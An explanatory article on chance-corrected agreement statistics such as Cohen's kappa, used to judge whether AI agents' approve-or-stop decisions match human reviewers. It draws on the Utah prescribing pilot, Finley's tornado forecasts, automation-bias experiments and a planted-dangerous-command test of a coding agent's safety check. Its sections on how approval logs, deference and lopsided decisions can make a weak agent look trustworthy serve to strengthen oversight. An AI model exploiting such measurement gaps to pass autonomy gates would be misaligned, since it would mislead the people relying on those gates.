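# Chance-corrected agreement statistics for judging whether AI agents match human decisions

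## Why high agreement can mean nothing when one decision dominates

Agreement statistics measure how often two judges reach the same verdict on the same cases. Researchers in medicine and many other fields use them to check ratings and diagnoses. Companies and regulators now also use them to decide whether an AI agent may act without a person's approval. An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as answering questions.

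The agent works on a decision stream, which is a sequence of cases that each require someone to choose an action. Here the choice is mostly between "approve" and "stop", where stopping means refusing a case, blocking it or passing it up to a person. People have decided the same cases, so we can count how often the agent chose as they did. Someone must then decide whether the match is good enough. An autonomy gate is a rule that sets in advance what evidence the agent must show.

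Utah has such a gate for prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company Doctronic use its AI to renew existing prescriptions in three phases. In the first, physicians review every decision for 250 patients before anything goes to a pharmacy. In the second, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. In the third, they review a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. One benchmark is the "physician concordance rate", the share of cases on which the physician and the AI agree, but the plan sets no minimum for it. In support of its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time.

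An agreement rate like 99.2% is hard to interpret without knowing how varied the decisions were. If people approve nearly everything, an agent that approves everything will agree with them nearly always, without examining any cases. Such one-sided decisions are common. For example, users of one coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

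### The two-by-two table

With two judges and two actions, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Human stops | Human approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stops** | a (both stop) | c (needless stop) |
| **Agent approves** | b (missed stop) | d (both approve) |

A missed stop is a case that the human stopped and the agent approved. A needless stop is the reverse. Both names take the human's decision as the standard by convention, but the human may have been wrong, in which case a "needless" stop was the better decision.

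Write n for the total, a + b + c + d. Raw agreement, written p_o, is the share of cases on which the two chose the same action:

p_o = (a + d) / n

The stop rate, which statisticians call the prevalence, is the share of cases that a judge stops, (a + b)/n for the human and (a + c)/n for the agent. It comes from the row and column totals, called the marginals, which show how often each judge uses each action but not whether the two use it on the same cases.

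Meteorologists use the same table to check yes-or-no forecasts against the weather. They call the cells hits (a), misses (b), false alarms (c) and correct negatives (d), and they call raw agreement accuracy. *Forecast verification*, a guide by the JWGFVR, a working group of forecast researchers, warns that accuracy can mislead because the most common category heavily influences it. The formula for accuracy adds a and d, and when stops are rare, d is so large that a could fall to zero and barely change the sum.

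### Four agents

In an invented example, a human decides 10,000 cases and stops 200 of them (2%). Four agents decide the same cases.

| Agent | a (both stop) | b (missed) | c (needless) | d (both approve) | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-approve | 0 | 200 | 0 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| Random-stop | 4 | 196 | 196 | 9,604 | 96.1% |
| Cautious | 150 | 50 | 250 | 9,550 | 97.0% |
| Lenient | 80 | 120 | 40 | 9,760 | 98.4% |

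The top two rows are trivial policies, meaning policies that ignore the case. Always-approve approves every case. Random-stop stops 2% of cases at random, and its row gives the expected counts. On average, it stops 4 of the 200 cases the human stopped and 196 of the 9,800 the human approved. That is 200 stops in total, the same number as the human, so matching the human's stop rate doesn't show that an agent can tell one case from another.

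The cautious agent has clearly learned something. It stopped three quarters of the cases that the human stopped. Of the 400 cases it stopped, the human also stopped 150, compared with 1 in 50 cases overall. Yet its raw agreement is one percentage point lower than that of the agent that approves everything.

Always-approve agrees with the human on every case the human approved, which is c + d, while any other agent agrees on a + d. An agent therefore beats always-approve on raw agreement only if a is larger than c, meaning it makes more correct stops than needless ones. The lenient agent makes 80 correct stops and 40 needless ones, so it agrees with the human on 40 more cases in 10,000 than always-approve does. The cautious agent makes 150 correct stops and 250 needless ones, so it agrees on 100 fewer. Raw agreement penalizes needless and missed stops equally, and where stops are rare, an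 agent has far more chances to make a needless one.

People seldom want the two kinds of error to count equally. A needless stop may take a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a missed stop may do much more harm. In that case the cautious agent is better than the lenient one, even though it ranks below both the lenient agent and always-approve when errors count equally. Utah's regulator looks at more than the number of disagreements. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic supplied analyses that grade each disagreement by medical risk, and the cases reported in the first months ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

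Raw agreement also separates good agents from bad ones less well when stops are rare. An agent that always approves scores one minus the stop rate, so at a stop rate of 2% it falls only two percentage points short of a perfect agent. At one stop in a thousand, the gap is a tenth of a point. At a stop rate of 50%, the gap is 50 points, and a score of 90% is far better than always approving would achieve.

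Utah's early results show the difference. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that over five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information in the rest. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases to a physician, who judged the escalation appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious 31% of the time. If a physician's wish for more information counts as a stop, those percentages are enough to rebuild the table. Out of every 100 cases:

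- both stopped about 19;
- the AI missed about 6 stops;
- the AI made about 9 needless stops;
- both approved about 66.

Raw agreement was 85%. The physicians chose to stop in about 26% of cases, so an AI that always renewed would have agreed with them about 74% of the time. The 85% agreement here is therefore much better evidence that the AI tells cases apart than the 98.0% in the invented example. However, the physicians were judging the AI's recommendations and the information it had gathered, which is a weaker test than deciding the cases afresh.

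Doctronic itself claims a higher figure, 97% agreement with doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Data the company reported to the state show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September. Readers cannot reconstruct the table of AI and doctor decisions from a single percentage. If the 97% covers only the requests that the AI chose to renew, rather than all requests, it leaves out every case where the AI stopped needlessly. The state's agreement with the company partly guards against this by requiring monthly reports with separate agreement rates for the requests the AI accepted and those it denied.

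### The Finley forecasts

Meteorologists met this problem in 1884, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. From March to May, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts, usually twice a day, for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Each forecast stated whether conditions in a district favoured tornadoes. Finley then published the percentage that were correct.

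| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months after his paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 98.2% of the time, without studying the weather. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the same table and percentages.

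The rule about a and c explains the result. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so never forecasting a tornado would have been correct 44 more times than his forecasts were. The monthly figures that Murphy reprints show one exception. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, Finley predicted tornadoes only 10 times, was right 8 times, and missed 6 tornadoes. Those 558 forecasts were 98.6% correct, and never forecasting a tornado would have scored 97.5%.

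Finley's forecasts did show some skill. If he had scattered his 100 tornado warnings at random over the 2,803 occasions, about 2 could be expected to come true, but 28 did. He had also issued a warning on more than half of the occasions with a tornado. The percentage correct was misleading both on its own, because it made the forecasts look nearly perfect, and in comparison with the trivial policy, because it made them look worse than useless.

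Gilbert and others soon proposed scores that credited only success beyond chance. Gilbert's score for Finley's table was 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce asked what fraction of the forecasts would have to come from an infallible forecaster if the rest were random, and got 0.523. In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle took the percentage correct, removed the part that chance would produce, and got 0.355. All three scores have a maximum of 1, for perfect forecasts, but they differ considerably on the same 2,803 forecasts.

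Doolittle did not believe in the 0.355 because it averaged two different kinds of prediction, and thought that subtracting chance from such an average "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen came to a similar view in 1893, and thought it almost as hopeless to put a single number on the worth of a forecast as on the worth of a person or a nation. Later researchers mostly ignored the warning or had not read it. As Murphy points out, P. Heidke proposed Doolittle's formula again in 1926, and it is now called the Heidke skill score. JWGFVR also list it as Cohen's kappa, the name that people who compare AI agents with human judges are likely to know.

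### The general form of a chance correction

Kappa and most of its rivals share one formula:

(p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is chance agreement, which the coefficient treats as uninformative and subtracts. The numerator is the observed agreement minus p_e, and the denominator is the value the numerator would have if the two judges agreed on everything. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when agreement equals p_e, and negative when agreement is below p_e. Weather forecasters interpret the same expression as a skill score, which measures how much a forecast improves on a reference forecast that requires no skill.

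The dispute is over p_e, because p_o is found by counting. The choice of p_e can change the coefficient greatly even when the agent's decisions stay the same. For example, the cautious agent has a raw agreement of 97.0%. If uninformative judges would toss fair coins, p_e is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.47/0.5, or 0.94. If the proper reference is instead to always approve, p_e is 0.98 and the coefficient is −0.01/0.02, or −0.5.

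Neither choice of p_e puts the cautious agent ahead of always-approve, which has the higher coefficient at both 0.5 (0.96 against 0.94) and 0.98 (0 against −0.5). When p_e is the same for every agent, the formula only rescales raw agreement, so the agent with the higher p_o still has the higher coefficient. The order can change only if p_e depends on how each agent behaves. Kappa's p_e does, because it is calculated from the marginals of both judges. On this stream, an agent that approves nearly everything gets a larger deduction than one that stops more often.

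Experts disagree about which estimate of chance agreement, p_e, is right. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, note that almost everyone regards plain percentage agreement as the most flawed index because it makes no allowance for chance, but that the consensus ends there. JWGFVR questions the use of random chance as a baseline and suggests that in meteorology the long-term average is often a better one.

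The choice has large effects in ordinary research. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but their Fleiss' kappa, a version of the coefficient for more than two raters, was 0.027. Those two figures imply that p_e was also about 97%, so the correction removed nearly all of the observed agreement. On five other items, all the raters gave the same answer for every extract. Agreement was 100%, but kappa could not be calculated because p_e was 1, which makes the formula divide zero by zero. The same happens when an agent and a human both approve every case in a trial. They agree completely, but the trial doesn't show what the agent would do with a case that should be stopped.

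### A dominant action is not the same as easy cases

One action dominates when it makes up a large share of the decisions, which anyone can read off the marginals. Whether the cases are easy is a separate matter that depends on their content. A case is easy when almost any competent judge would get it right. People often explain high agreement by saying that the cases were easy, when they have only observed that most of the answers were the same.

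Easy cases and a dominant decision can each occur without the other. If an office must reject unsigned forms and half the forms arrive unsigned, every case is easy but no decision dominates. Always making the same decision would match the staff only half the time, so an agent that scores 100% has at least learned to check for a signature. At an insurer where 2% of claims are fraudulent and carefully written to resemble honest ones, approval dominates. Always approving scores 98%, though hardly any claim is easy to clear with confidence.

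Gilbert used rarity as a measure of difficulty. He said Finley's "serious fallacy" was to treat forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes as equally difficult, but his own correction used only how often tornadoes occurred and how often Finley forecast them. H. A. Hazen, another critic whom Murphy discusses, came closer to separating rarity from difficulty in 1887. He contrasted the chance of a tornado on any day of the year with the chance on the 50 or so "special days" when tornadoes were very likely. A forecast of no tornado took judgement on those days but little effort on most others.

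A dominant action and easy cases need different remedies. Comparing an agent with a trivial policy, or subtracting a p_e computed from the marginals, accounts for a dominant action. Neither method can detect easy cases, because two streams can have the same a, b, c and d even if one is full of obvious cases and the other of close calls. Detecting easy cases requires sorting the cases by something other than the decision. For this reason, JWGFVR advise forecasters to split their results by season, region or weather intensity, and caution that a pooled score is weighted towards the most common conditions in the sample, such as days with no severe weather. Zhao and colleagues also list skewed distributions and task difficulty as separate factors. They report that experts disagree about which of them an index should use to estimate chance agreement, and about which of them existing indices do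 use. Any of the usual corrections would leave the agent with a perfect coefficient on the unsigned forms, however badly it might do on the first form with a doubtful signature.

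## Collecting human decisions that can serve as a standard

Every figure in the agreement table depends on the human decisions in its columns. If the person had already seen the agent's answer, or was judging something different from what the agent judged, no statistic can correct for this afterwards. Before calculating anything, the people running a trial have to settle whose decisions to collect, on which cases, and what the people making them may see.

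### Shadow mode and approval logs

Paired decisions usually come from shadow mode or approval logs. In shadow mode, the agent runs on real cases, but its decisions have no effect and the person deciding each case does not see them. An approval log records whether a person accepted or rejected each action the agent proposed.

Engineers often use "shadow mode" to mean only that the agent's decisions have no effect. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes it as running the agent on real inputs while blocking irreversible actions and all writes to outside systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the new policy logs what it would have done while the existing controller still acts. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, recommends running an agent beside the existing process before giving it more autonomy, because this reveals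 missing data and false escalations. Measuring agreement also requires hiding the agent's answer from staff until they have decided, because a person who reads it first is no longer an independent judge.

Approval logs cost almost nothing, since people produce them in the course of ordinary work. But they often leave out the agent's stops, as Doctronic's 97% may do, because a stop gives nobody a proposal to approve. Suppose the human in the invented example reviewed only the cases that each agent approved, and judged them exactly as before. The acceptance rate, d/(b + d), would be:

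- 98.0% for always-approve and for random-stop;
- 98.8% for the lenient agent;
- 99.5% for the cautious agent.

The cautious agent now ranks first, but its 250 needless stops no longer count against it, so an agent that approved one safe case and stopped the other 9,999 would score 100%.

Approval logs also inflate agreement through deference. Suppose the log does include the agent's stops, and that the person, on seeing a proposal they would have decided differently, gives way a fraction δ of the time. The log then shows

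recorded agreement = p_o + δ(1 − p_o)

where p_o is the raw agreement that a blind comparison would have found. If people give way half the time, always-approve rises from 98.0% to 99.0% and the cautious agent from 97.0% to 98.5%. If they always give way, every agent scores 100%. Nobody can work back from the log to p_o without knowing δ, and the log contains nothing from which to estimate it.

### How far people defer

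Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contrary information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Seeing an AI's suggestion can strongly influence a person's decision. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An approval log would have counted each wrong suggestion that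 a reader adopted as agreement. Because the researchers made up the suggestions, the results show how people respond to supposed AI advice but provide little evidence of how often a working product misleads them.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how deferring to a model affects its score. They recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, five per excerpt. When people labeled the New York conversations unaided, a majority of the five gave only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had given. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, this rose to 81 to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Under the formula above, it is as if the groups had dropped between two thirds and four fifths of their disagreements with GPT-4. GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and needless labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79,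 although its labels had not changed. These labels called for interpretation and the annotators were crowd workers, so experts deciding clearer cases may defer less.

Some experiments have found much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported assessments of whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. They changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, abandoning a correct judgement in 38 cases (about 7% of assessments) and a wrong one in 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Such distrust also distorts an approval log, by making the agent look worse than it is.

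The order of events may explain part of the difference. In both of these experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. *Who Goes First?* (Lungren, 2022) tested the order directly in radiology. Participants who had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's decision were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and they took no longer. An organization that cannot run a blind trial can still ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the agent's proposal, and use that answer as the human decision.

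People also reject fewer proposals when rejecting takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly read from companies' emissions tables. Some had to type in the correct value for any figure they marked as wrong, and this group marked fewer. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer figures that were right. In an approval log, though, fewer rejections mean higher agreement. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a written reason, some of the recorded agreement comes from that difference in effort.

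### When the agent is the better judge

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of individual prompts, but they decide after seeing what the agent proposes. The same users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual prompts by reflex. Most single commands are also probably harmless, while a plan gives people more to object to, which could also explain the difference. Approval rates alone can't separate the two explanations, because nobody knows which of the approved commands should have been refused.

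Anthropic therefore ran a study in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 testers to work in a specially built coding environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands (143 − 6) and neither blocked 110 (1,053 − 137 − 6 − 800).

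| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The tester and the check made the same choice in 247 of 1,053 cases, a raw agreement of 23.5%. An autonomy gate set at 90% agreement with people, or even 50%, would have excluded the check, although it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. A policy of approving every command would have agreed with the testers in 910 cases (86.4%) but caught no dangerous commands.

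Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Every planted command was dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore does not show how often Anthropic's check blocks harmless commands. But these limits do not change what agreement measures, which is how closely an agent follows the people in the trial. Where those people are often wrong, a better agent has to disagree with them.

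### Fixing the unit and the list of actions

Two people can disagree about an agent's record because one counts commands and the other counts whole sessions. If a coding session contains 50 permission decisions and the agent differs from the human on one of them, they agree on 98% of the commands, but the session counts as a disagreement. The gap between Anthropic's figures for prompts and plans shows how much this choice can matter, even with the same users and agent.

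The unit should be the decision the agent would make alone if it passed the gate. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a framework in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill, and evaluates it on consecutive outputs of a single skill. Judging each skill separately stops many easy outputs in one kind of work from hiding poor performance in another.

Shadow mode has a further problem with agents that take many steps. If the agent chooses to open a different file from the one the person opened, its choice never takes effect, so nobody knows what it would have done next. Evaluators can instead give the agent the case as it stood before each of the person's decisions and compare only the next action. This produces pairs of decisions that can be compared directly, but it doesn't show how the agent recovers from its own mistakes.

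The list of actions needs the same care. Besides approving or stopping, people ask for more information, pass the case to a colleague, or approve with a change, and someone has to decide how to categorize each of these responses. In the Utah prescribing pilot, counting a physician's wish for more information as a stop gave 85% agreement between physicians and the AI. Counting the same responses as approvals would give about 91%. Either choice may be reasonable, but an organization that chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that favours its agent.

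The person and the agent also need the same list of options and the same information. If only the person can telephone a customer, some of their disagreements will come from what the person learned on the call. If the person can postpone a case but the agent must either approve or stop it, the postponed cases won't fit in the agreement table. Those are likely to be the hard cases, so dropping them overstates how well the agent matches the person.

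### One reviewer or a panel

The standard that takes the least effort to collect is a single reviewer's decisions. It may be the right one if the agent acts only for that person, such as an assistant that sorts their mail. In other work, the reviewer represents a policy that many people apply, and personal habits make the reviewer's decisions a less accurate guide to that policy. Beck and colleagues found that people with unfavourable attitudes to AI caught more of its errors than people with favourable ones, even though each figure they checked was plainly right or wrong.

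When few cases deserve stopping, even a low error rate can make a reviewer's decisions a poor standard for judging an agent. Suppose that 2% of cases deserve stopping and that the reviewer errs on 3% of cases of either kind. Out of 10,000 cases, the reviewer correctly stops 194 of the 200 that deserve it and wrongly stops 294 of the other 9,800, so three fifths of the reviewer's stops are mistakes. An agent that never erred would agree with this reviewer on 97% of cases, but it would be scored as missing 294 of the reviewer's 488 stops.

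A panel of three such people, deciding each case separately and going with the majority, reduces the problem. The panel errs on about 0.26% of cases. It stops about 225 cases, about 26 of them by mistake, so the faultless agent now appears to miss about 26 of the 225 stops. A panel costs three times as much per case, but an organization can save money by using it only on a sample, perhaps with extra cases of the kinds that people tend to stop.

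Researchers also have to fix the rule for combining votes in advance. If one vote is enough to stop a case, the panel wrongly stops almost 9% of the cases that deserve approval. If all three members must vote to stop it, the panel misses almost 9% of the cases that deserve stopping. Schroeder and colleagues tried several rules on the same unaided labels. When they required three of the five people to give a label, the group's labels included 40% of GPT-4's. That figure fell to 24% when they required four people and to 8% when they required all five.

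This arithmetic assumes that people err independently. Reviewers who learned from the same manual may misread the same rule, and a majority vote will confirm the mistake. Showing them all the same AI suggestion has a similar effect. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators influenced by the same suggestions may overstate the quality of their work.

### Agreement between people as a benchmark

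People rarely agree completely, so it seems unfair to demand that an agent agree with them completely. A common benchmark is how often two people agree on the same cases, which makes some allowance for hard cases. However, when people choose the same action in most cases, an agent that always chooses that action can beat this benchmark.

Take the same people, who err on 3% of cases when 2% deserve stopping. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

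0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.942

Always-approve agrees with one of them when that person rightly approves a good case or wrongly approves a bad one:

0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.951

The two people agree with each other on 94.2% of cases, while a policy that uses no information about the case agrees with each of them on 95.1%. If the passing threshold were set at the human agreement rate, this policy would exceed it by 0.9 percentage points.

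The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Write e for each person's error rate and q for the share of cases that deserve stopping. Always-approve's agreement with a person exceeds the agreement between two people by

(e − q)(1 − 2e)

which is positive whenever e is larger than q, as long as people are right more than half the time. On a stream where 2% of cases deserve stopping, people must be right more than 98% of the time before they agree with each other more than they agree with always-approve. Where one case in a thousand deserves stopping, they must be right 99.9% of the time.

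Another problem is that the benchmark falls as the reviewers get worse, so a company that compares its agent with tired or untrained staff sets the agent an easier target. Errors that reviewers share raise the benchmark, and an agent that avoids those errors will then fall short of it.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses agreement between people more carefully. Its test is for researchers who want a large language model to replace human annotators, the people who label data. It compares the model with each annotator in turn, based on how well each matches the other annotators. The test requires labels from several people, preferably at least three, because with only two there is no group for the model to match.

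1. Set one person aside.
2. For each case, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. Credit the model with the case if its share is at least as high as the person's, and credit the person if theirs is at least as high as the model's. A tie credits both.
4. Average the credits over all cases. This gives one figure for the model, ρ_f, and one for the person, ρ_h.
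5. Use a t-test to check whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
6. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on eight of the datasets with no worked examples in the prompt, and on nine with other ways of prompting. Success often depended on the question. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Usually, 50 to 100 cases were enough with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1.

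Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a policy like always-approve can pass the test. In one of their datasets, experts scored summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency, and the majority score was 5 for 89% of the summaries. A model that gave every summary a 5 would tie on at least 89% of cases and pass.

The same happens with the three error-prone reviewers. Always-approve differs from the person set aside only when that person stops a case. It loses if both of the others also stop the case, which happens 1.8% of the time, and wins if both approve it, which happens 2.8% of the time. All other cases are ties, so ρ_f is 98.2% and ρ_h is 97.2%, and with enough cases always-approve would pass even with no allowance. Better reviewers would not prevent this, because against people who never erred, always-approve would lose only the 2% of cases that deserve stopping, well within an allowance of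 0.1.

Calderon and colleagues propose a correction for lopsided labels. It weights each case by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that all the stops together count as much as all the approvals. Compared with reviewers who make no errors, always-approve ties on every approval and loses on every stop. The resulting gap of 0.5 is far larger than any recommended allowance. Compared with the error-prone reviewers, the weighted gap is only about 0.17, if cases where the other two reviewers disagree are labelled stop or approve at random. Always-approve would fail with an allowance of 0.1 or 0.15, but with enough cases it would still pass with the 0.2 recommended for experts.

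A newer test, from *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), replaces raw agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient with the same general form as kappa. The test draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's, and compares alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the all-human panel. By default, the model passes if it increases the panel's disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) had already proposed replacing one annotator with a model, but it tested whether agreement stays equivalent, whereas *AltRA-Test* also lets a model pass if it raises agreement.

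Always-approve fails this test on the running example. The three reviewers have an alpha of about 0.37, and replacing one of them with always-approve lowers it to about 0.18, which exceeds the permitted drop of 0.06. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that labelled at random never passed when alpha among the people was above 0.1, and they advise against using the test when that alpha is below 0.2. They also checked the test on images with known labels. It passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

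However, images with known labels are a favourable case. Omar and colleagues say that a bias shared by people and the model limits every test that relies on human labels. If the reviewers and the agent all misread the same clause in a contract, the panel will still agree perfectly after the agent replaces a reviewer.

### Finding out who was right

In Anthropic's tester study, the tester and the check both let a dangerous command through in 110 cases. These cases would count in the agent's favour in an agreement table, and they make up 45% of all the cases on which the two agreed. Finding such shared errors requires a standard that doesn't come from either of the original decisions.

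One option is adjudication, in which somebody with more time or expertise decides the case again without knowing which answer came from the agent. The adjudicator should see a random sample of the agreed cases as well as the disagreements. In the tester study, sending only the disagreements would have meant examining 806 cases and missing all 110 shared mistakes. The results give error rates for both the person and the agent, which a gate can then compare. Where only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant of their test in which the expert labels a subset, and the model and less expert people are compared on how well they match those labels.

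Seeded cases are cases with known answers planted among the ordinary ones, and they test the reviewer as well as the agent. Weber and Taneja recommend planting them periodically, because a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, checking declined over a session, with testers blocking about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

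Reviewers' measured accuracy depends heavily on which errors the designer plants. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke one of the task's written definitions. Planting only obvious errors would have made the reviewers look much more reliable than they were on errors that took some understanding to catch. The set should also include sound cases that look suspicious, since otherwise a reviewer could score best by stopping every case.

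Later outcomes can settle some cases without anyone's judgement, such as when a customer disputes a payment or a software change causes a fault. But outcomes can take months to arrive, and they are mostly available for cases that somebody approved. If a bank stops a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was honest, so outcomes reveal fraud the bank missed much more readily than honest payments it stopped. Where a wrong approval would do little harm, the bank can let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise stop and see how many turn out to be fraudulent.

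## Computing Cohen's kappa and reading the result

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for studies in which two judges sort the same cases into categories and nobody has an answer key. He treated the judges as equals, so kappa measures how closely they match, not which of them is right. He assumed that the cases are independent, that the categories cover every case without overlapping, and that neither judge knows the other's answers. The last condition holds in shadow mode with hidden answers but not in an ordinary approval log.

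Cohen described kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration" (quoted in Kilem Gwet's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*). The result therefore depends on how much agreement we attribute to chance.

### Chance agreement from the marginals

Kappa has the general form (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). Cohen defined p_e as how often two judges would agree if each kept their own stop rate but decided independently. Banerjee et al. (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, likewise base p_e on the judges' observed marginals and the assumption that their reports are statistically independent, and note that kappa allows the judges to have different rates.

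If two decisions are independent, the chance that both are "stop" is one stop rate times the other, and the same goes for approvals. Adding the two products gives

p_e = (a + b)/n × (a + c)/n + (c + d)/n × (b + d)/n

In the running example, the human stops 2% of cases and the cautious agent stops 4%. Independent judges with those rates would both stop 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008 of the cases and both approve 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.9408 of them, so p_e is 0.9416. The cautious agent's raw agreement is 0.97, and its kappa is

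(0.97 − 0.9416) / (1 − 0.9416) = 0.0284 / 0.0584 = 0.486

The same calculation works directly on the four counts. Multiply the top and bottom of the formula by n². The top becomes n(a + d) − (a + b)(a + c) − (c + d)(b + d), and after writing n as a + b + c + d and expanding, everything cancels except 2ad − 2bc. On the bottom, n² is the human's two totals added together, times the agent's two totals added together. That expands into four products, and subtracting the two that make up p_e leaves the other two:

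κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

The quantity ad − bc is positive when the agent stops a larger share of the cases the human stopped than of the cases the human approved. The denominator divided by n is the number of disagreements expected if the agent and the human judged independently. Kappa therefore equals one minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreements. The cautious agent disagreed with the human 300 times, against an expected 584, so its kappa is 1 − 300/584 = 0.486, as before.

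| Agent | Raw agreement | p_e | Disagreements | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-approve | 98.0% | 98.0% | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Random-stop | 96.1% | 96.1% | 392 | 392 | 0 |
| Cautious | 97.0% | 94.2% | 300 | 584 | 0.486 |
| Lenient | 98.4% | 96.8% | 160 | 315 | 0.492 |

Both trivial policies now score nothing, and the cautious agent, which ranked below always-approve on raw agreement, is far above it.

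Kappa does the same for Sergeant Finley. The Heidke skill score of weather forecasting is the same formula, and for the 1884 tornado forecasts it gives

2(28 × 2,680 − 23 × 72) / (51 × 2,703 + 100 × 2,752) = 0.355

which is the figure Doolittle reached in 1888. Never forecasting a tornado gets 0, although it was right more often than Finley.

### Why a policy that ignores the case scores zero

The zeros in the table would also appear with other numbers. Suppose the human stops m of the n cases, and an agent stops k of the n at random. The agent has a k/n chance of stopping each case the human stopped, so the expected number that both stop is mk/n.

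With m, k and n fixed, a determines the rest of the table: b is m − a, c is k − a, and d is n − m − k + a. Substituting these into the top of the formula gives

ad − bc = na − mk

The expected value of na is mk, so the expected value of the numerator is 0. The denominator contains only m, k and n, which chance does not affect. Expected kappa is therefore 0 for every k, whether the agent stops no cases, all of them or a random number in between. The exception is when both judges give one and the same answer to every case, which makes kappa undefined.

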